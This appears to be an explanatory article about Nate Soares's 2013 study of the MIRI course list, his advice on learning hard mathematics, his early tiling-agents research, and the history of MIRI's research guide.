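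Someone defended Soares by pointing out that "parallel" can be defined in other ways, such as lines that always stay the same distance apart. But these definitions are equivalent only if you assume the fifth postulate, so you can't switch between them when discussing the postulate itself. The picture that the word "parallel" brings to mind includes more than the definition does. Soares's larger point still holds, because mathematicians did find consistent geometries in which the fifth postulate is false.

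When another reader asked how he knew the postulate had bothered Euclid, Soares said that Euclid had avoided using it for as long as possible. He admitted this was weak evidence and pleaded "artistic license".

### Advice on learning difficult things

After about ten weeks of study, Soares wrote *On learning difficult things*, largely about what he had learned from *Model Theory*. His main advice was to study with a friend. When he got stuck, he had usually misread something or misremembered an earlier concept, and someone looking over his shoulder could have corrected him in seconds. Asking online meant explaining a lot of context, and he felt stupid doing it, so he would reread everything instead, which took hours. He thought the friend didn't need to know more than the student, as long as the two made different mistakes.

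Soares hadn't managed to follow this advice, because nobody he knew well had the time or patience to read along with him. So he had good evidence that studying alone is slow, but he hadn't tested whether a partner would fix the problem.

He also advised people to **reread hard chapters**. Each chapter of *Model Theory* took him about three passes. On the first, he learned the words and symbols and checked each step of the proofs without really understanding them. On the second, he worked out what the theorems meant, though they still seemed like a random selection. On the third, he understood what problem they solved and why the authors had chosen them.

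Dunlosky and colleagues rated rereading as a poor technique, but the studies they reviewed mostly tested how well people remember a text. Those studies are weaker evidence about people who reread to understand something new on each pass.

One commenter raised a stronger objection, arguing that material that needs three readings takes longer to learn, and that you understand it less well and forget it sooner. The commenter recommended reading the easiest book that teaches something relevant you don't know well, and repeating until the hard book becomes easy. Soares said this was one reason he had moved on to a logic textbook, which he found very easy after *Model Theory*. Another reader pointed out that it can be hard to know in advance whether a book is too difficult or just needs more effort.

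Third, he advised readers to **expect to waste some study time**. When he met a surprising idea, he often read fiction or dealt with email before he could face it. At other times he felt wide awake but couldn't follow simple proofs that were clear after a rest. Some commenters found that switching to another subject or another book on the same subject solved this problem.

Soares suggested that if you have read a chapter and still can't do the problems, you explain the chapter to someone or write out an explanation in a text file. He typed long notes on model theory, sketching the proofs and saying why they mattered. This showed him what he had only thought he understood, and often made "unapproachable" problems easy.

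Finally, he advised people not to fill their schedules. A packed schedule stressed him even when he had time for everything in it, and he suspected that deliberately doing less might let him get more done in the long run.

### Spaced repetition

Soares didn't mention spaced repetition in the post, but a commenter recommended it. Spaced repetition software asks you about each fact again after a delay, which usually grows as you keep remembering the answer. The commenter took three days over each chapter:

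1. On the first day, read the chapter without doing the exercises, and note every term, definition and identity you will need.
2. On the second day, put these into the software and review them.
3. On the third day, read the chapter thoroughly and do the exercises.

The commenter took about a month to read a book this way, so they read several at once. They had been using the software for only about six months and couldn't yet say how well it worked in the long run.

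*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda et al., 2006), a review of 317 experiments, provides strong evidence that people generally remember more when they spread their study out. But these experiments tested the recall of verbal material, and remembering a definition is only part of understanding a proof.

Another commenter noted that switching between books might also help, because it mixes topics. In a trial by Doug Rohrer and colleagues in 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes, some students got assignments that mixed several kinds of problems, while others practised one kind at a time. On a surprise test a month after the last assignment, the students who had mixed problems scored 61% and the others scored 38%. This is good evidence for mixing problems, but only indirect evidence for switching between textbooks.

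*Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, a later LessWrong post, calls daily review with this software its most important advice. One reader, who had tried several times to make it a habit, disagreed. The mathematical benefit may also come from writing the questions. According to Matuschak, in *Using spaced repetition systems to see through a piece of mathematics*, Michael Nielsen used such questions to break a result into very small pieces until he could almost see why it was true, but noted that this doesn't really require the software.

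### What to read first

Soares added advice on what to read to *The mechanics of my recent productivity* because a reader who had received it privately told him that other people would want it too. For people with a background like his, he recommended *Naïve Set Theory*, then *Computability and Logic*, then the first two chapters of *Model Theory*.

Soares read *Model Theory* before *Computability and Logic*. He recommended the reverse order so that readers would get the practice in logic that he had lacked.

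## What did the series lead to?

Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still at Google. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page dates his walkthrough of one of MIRI's papers to 13 December, the day after his four months of study ended. He became a MIRI research associate in January 2014 and a full-time researcher on 1 April. On 1 June 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

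Soares later credited the course list with starting him on this path. It is harder to tell how much the reviews themselves helped. Muehlhauser was already suggesting books to him in the autumn, so MIRI knew about his studies before the workshop. But MIRI offered him the job after he had worked with its researchers in person. He later advised others who wanted to be hired to study first, then show at a workshop or two that they could contribute.

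In his first post as executive director, Soares wrote that he had produced a dozen papers in the previous year, half of them as lead author. Six of the papers supported MIRI's new technical agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. He had also attended six conferences and written a replacement for the course list.

### Tiling agents and Fallenstein's Monster

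Much of Soares's early research was about agents that build their own successors. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) says that agents "tile" if they can approve building agents similar to themselves without running into Gödel's results. Löb's theorem makes this difficult when an AI and its successor reason from the same axioms. Suppose each takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves the goal. The agent can show that its successor's proof about a particular action would be right only if it can already prove the same thing itself. It would therefore have to check all its successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

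One way around this is to use a sequence of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, T₀. Each later theory adds the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can then trust a successor that uses T₂, but after three generations the successor uses T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own.

MIRI's researchers tried to avoid running out of positions on the ladder with a technique called parametric polymorphism. Roughly, all the agents use the same written theory, which contains an unspecified number κ. If the theory proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1, as long as κ is greater than 0. The number serves as the position on the ladder, but nobody has to choose a starting position.

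Benja Fallenstein, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, found that one version of this technique still loses mathematical strength. Fallenstein's Monster is a formal system that avoids the loss, and Soares wrote the technical report on it. The report also describes a way of limiting an agent's goal that allows a less restrictive version of parametric polymorphism.

The result was modest. Soares himself called the system "hackish" and described another partial solution of Fallenstein's as more elegant and among MIRI's favourites. But he had found his first model theory textbook almost unreadable only a few months earlier, so he had quickly learned enough to contribute.

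An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and can always prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. It can then leave the job to the successor. If every successor does the same, the button never gets pressed. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. A good theory of tiling has to give agents enough trust to build successors, but not so much that they can put things off forever.

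At least some of the people who worked on the proof-based approach have since become less interested in it. In the comments on *seeking collaborators*, a November 2024 LessWrong post, one participant said they had lost interest because results based on probability seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

### The guide that replaced the list

MIRI announced on 6 November 2014 that Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* replaced Helm's list. The main changes were:

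| Subject | Helm's list | Soares's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos | Halmos |
| Logic and computability | Mendelson, Cutland and Sipser | *Computability and Logic* |
| Model theory | Chang and Keisler | Chang and Keisler, chapters 1–2; later Enderton's introduction to logic |
| Probability | Mitzenmacher and Upfal; Feller | Jaynes; Koller and Friedman |
| Linear algebra, discrete mathematics, category theory | Recommended | Optional |
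| Provability logic | Not a separate subject | *The Logic of Provability*, chapters 1–5 |
| Decision theory and game theory | A closing mention | Textbooks by Peterson and Tadelis |
| Psychology | Two books | Dropped |
| Functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Recommended | Dropped |
| Machine learning and AI | Recommended | Dropped, then restored |

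*Computability and Logic* was added to the guide, as Soares had urged in his review. It replaced Cutland's and Mendelson's books, which a commenter had asked him to compare it with. The current guide recommends chapters 1–18, the same chapters he had recommended to people who want to understand incompleteness.

His trouble with Chang and Keisler also affected the guide. When a reader asked why model theory had apparently disappeared, Soares said that the subject was still important but the textbook was "rather brutal", and that people needed only the first two chapters or so. He later decided that Enderton's easier book was enough by itself. The guide also links to his walkthroughs of two MIRI papers, which he wrote while learning the material.

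Not every recommendation came from his own reading. Soares said he had heard good things about Tadelis's *Game Theory* but hadn't read it.

Soares explained in the comments that he and Helm had used different criteria. He thought that before MIRI turned to technical questions, Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI. Soares wanted only what people needed to understand MIRI's current research, so most of the guide consists of papers on particular problems, such as how to design an AI that lets people correct it. This made the guide much more useful to someone who wanted to join MIRI's research, but it would also go out of date when the research changed.

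### The objection about mainstream AI

The first version had no textbook on AI. A commenter who was writing AI code in his spare time said it was hard to take MIRI seriously when its work was so far from practice. He argued that all real AI programs rely on simplifications, and that a theory of safety is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions.

He compared the problem to searching for a route. If there are b choices at each step and the goal is k steps away, a search from the start may have to examine about bᵏ possibilities. Two searches that start from opposite ends and meet in the middle examine about 2 × bᵏᐟ². With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. He thought MIRI should likewise work backwards from designs that people could build while it worked forwards from theory.

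Soares replied that MIRI didn't yet know what it was searching for, because nobody could define "friendly" formally. He compared its work to Claude Shannon's in 1950, when Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. Shannon didn't need the chess programming tricks of his day to do that, although the people who built the machine that beat Garry Kasparov decades later did need practical methods.

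This is a good answer to the search argument, since you can search backwards only if you can recognize the goal. But Kaj Sotala pointed out that Shannon did know the rules of chess. If he had tried to find a method for winning any game, including football and tag, he would probably have made no progress. Sotala worried that practical AI research might show that one of MIRI's basic assumptions was wrong, and that MIRI wouldn't notice.

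His example was the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which a utility function can describe an agent's preferences if they satisfy a few consistency axioms. MIRI used this framework throughout its research. In the same discussion, Soares gave a roughly 15% chance that the framework would prove inadequate, so Sotala's worry wasn't far-fetched.

Soares agreed that knowledge of modern AI was useful but maintained that people didn't need it to understand MIRI's work at the time. He said he might add the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and it soon appeared near the bottom of the guide. In 2016 MIRI adopted a second research agenda, focused on machine learning, and the guide now lists statistics, machine learning and AI among the basics. The commenter probably helped get the textbook added, but the other changes followed from MIRI's new agenda.

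### Readers who did the same

At least three people later reviewed or took notes on books from the guide and named Soares as an inspiration.

The first, David, planned to review every book in the guide. In 2015 he posted a review of *Naïve Set Theory* and said he was following Soares's example. He was an experienced software developer but had only about two months of introductory university math, so he wrote for readers with a weaker background than Soares's.

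David thought Halmos's book was good but a bad place to start. He spent at least as much time on other sources as on the book, and put it down twice to finish easier ones. When the exercises became too hard, he postponed them until he had read an introduction to proofs. Halmos's use of "for some" and "for every" in English sentences also confused him, which supports Soares's complaint about the lack of symbols.

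Both men suggested replacing the book, Soares with something equally short and more modern, and David with a gentler introduction. A commenter on David's review recommended Enderton's *Elements of Set Theory*, which had more detail and was easier to remember. A longer book might suit beginners better, but it would take more time than Soares thought the subject deserved.

Alex Turner, who posted as TurnTrout, began *Becoming Stronger* in 2018 and described it as his journey through the research guide. He finished Halmos in just over a week while taking a heavy load of university courses. He was stuck on the proof of Zorn's lemma for three hours and eventually wrote his own outline because he found Halmos's version neither short nor intuitive.

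Turner wrote about the ideas that had surprised or confused him, rather than summarizing each chapter as Soares had. He tested himself by sketching each proof before he read it, and sometimes discovered that his sketch wasn't rigorous enough. This gave him some of the feedback a teacher would have given. He also invited readers to study with him, which Soares had recommended but hadn't managed to do.

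Turner called a post by Soares on motivation the most useful productivity advice he had ever read. In his review of *Computability and Logic*, he said that Soares's *Mental Context for Model Theory* had been extremely helpful and was a major reason he wanted to study more logic.

Turner liked *Computability and Logic* as much as Soares had, and did all the exercises in the chapters he completed. But after quoting Soares's description of minimization, he wrote that the book's definition had confused him for days. Minimization looks for the smallest y that makes f(x, y) equal to 0, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, let f(x, y) be 0 if y × y = x and 1 otherwise. If x is 9, the search stops at 3, but if x is 10, it never stops. Turner couldn't see how a function with missing values could count as computable. It can, because the procedure only has to find the value when there is one.

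Turner's series also moved away from the guide. Of his 22 posts, 15 are about books, and only about six of those books are in the guide. The other books cover subjects such as analysis, differential equations and economics.

In *Math Upskilling Notes*, David Udell (2022) named Soares, Turner and Zack Davis as his inspirations. He posted notes on Halmos, Axler and Jaynes, and chose his reading from three lists, including the "old MIRI research guide". By then, someone could follow Soares's example without relying mainly on MIRI's recommendations.

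### The guide's later standing

MIRI had promised to update the guide regularly, but changed it little after mid-2015. It replaced a few textbooks and added some on statistics and machine learning. *Mathematics for Computer Science* replaced Rosen's disputed book on discrete mathematics. A reader had suggested the replacement in a July 2017 review, but there is no evidence that the review caused the change.

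The influence is clearer for another reader, who asked in a LessWrong post, *Question*, whether MIRI had stopped updating its reading list. A MIRI employee replied with a list of the changes and added a notice to the top of the guide in March 2019. In the notice, the employee advised programmers to apply for workshops and engineering jobs, and told them they didn't need to know MIRI's research first. People who wanted to learn about the research could start with newer introductions and use the guide to look up particular topics.

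Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, answered a similar question in about 2021 in *Question especially for MIRI folks*. He wrote that the reading list hadn't really changed since before he joined in 2015, and that he had read almost none of the books, though he believed Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from them. He still recommended learning mathematics to people who wanted to understand how minds work for its own sake. But he advised anyone planning to study for two years and then ask MIRI for a job to talk to someone there first.

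A second notice, from June 2022, says that MIRI is hiring less and directs readers to other resources. The notice was still at the top of Soares's guide in July 2026.

MIRI's priorities have also changed. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page lists a new mission and strategy from 2024 and a later research agenda on governing AI to avoid human extinction. Abram Demski, whose work on logic and probability the guide recommends, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI. Soares now works largely on warning the public, and he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

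Some people outside MIRI still favoured broad study after the guide fell out of use. John Wentworth's *Study Guide* recommends learning a lot of material from many fields, although he expected most alignment researchers to disagree.

Soares's studying also still came up as an example in early 2025, when someone on LessWrong asked a commenter who had talked to both Soares and Turner how the two had become good researchers. The commenter first mentioned how much effort they had put into teaching themselves technical material, but also listed habits such as looking for concrete examples and noticing their own mistakes. The commenter estimated that all this takes a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years. Soares's 500 hours in 2013 were only about three months of full-time work.
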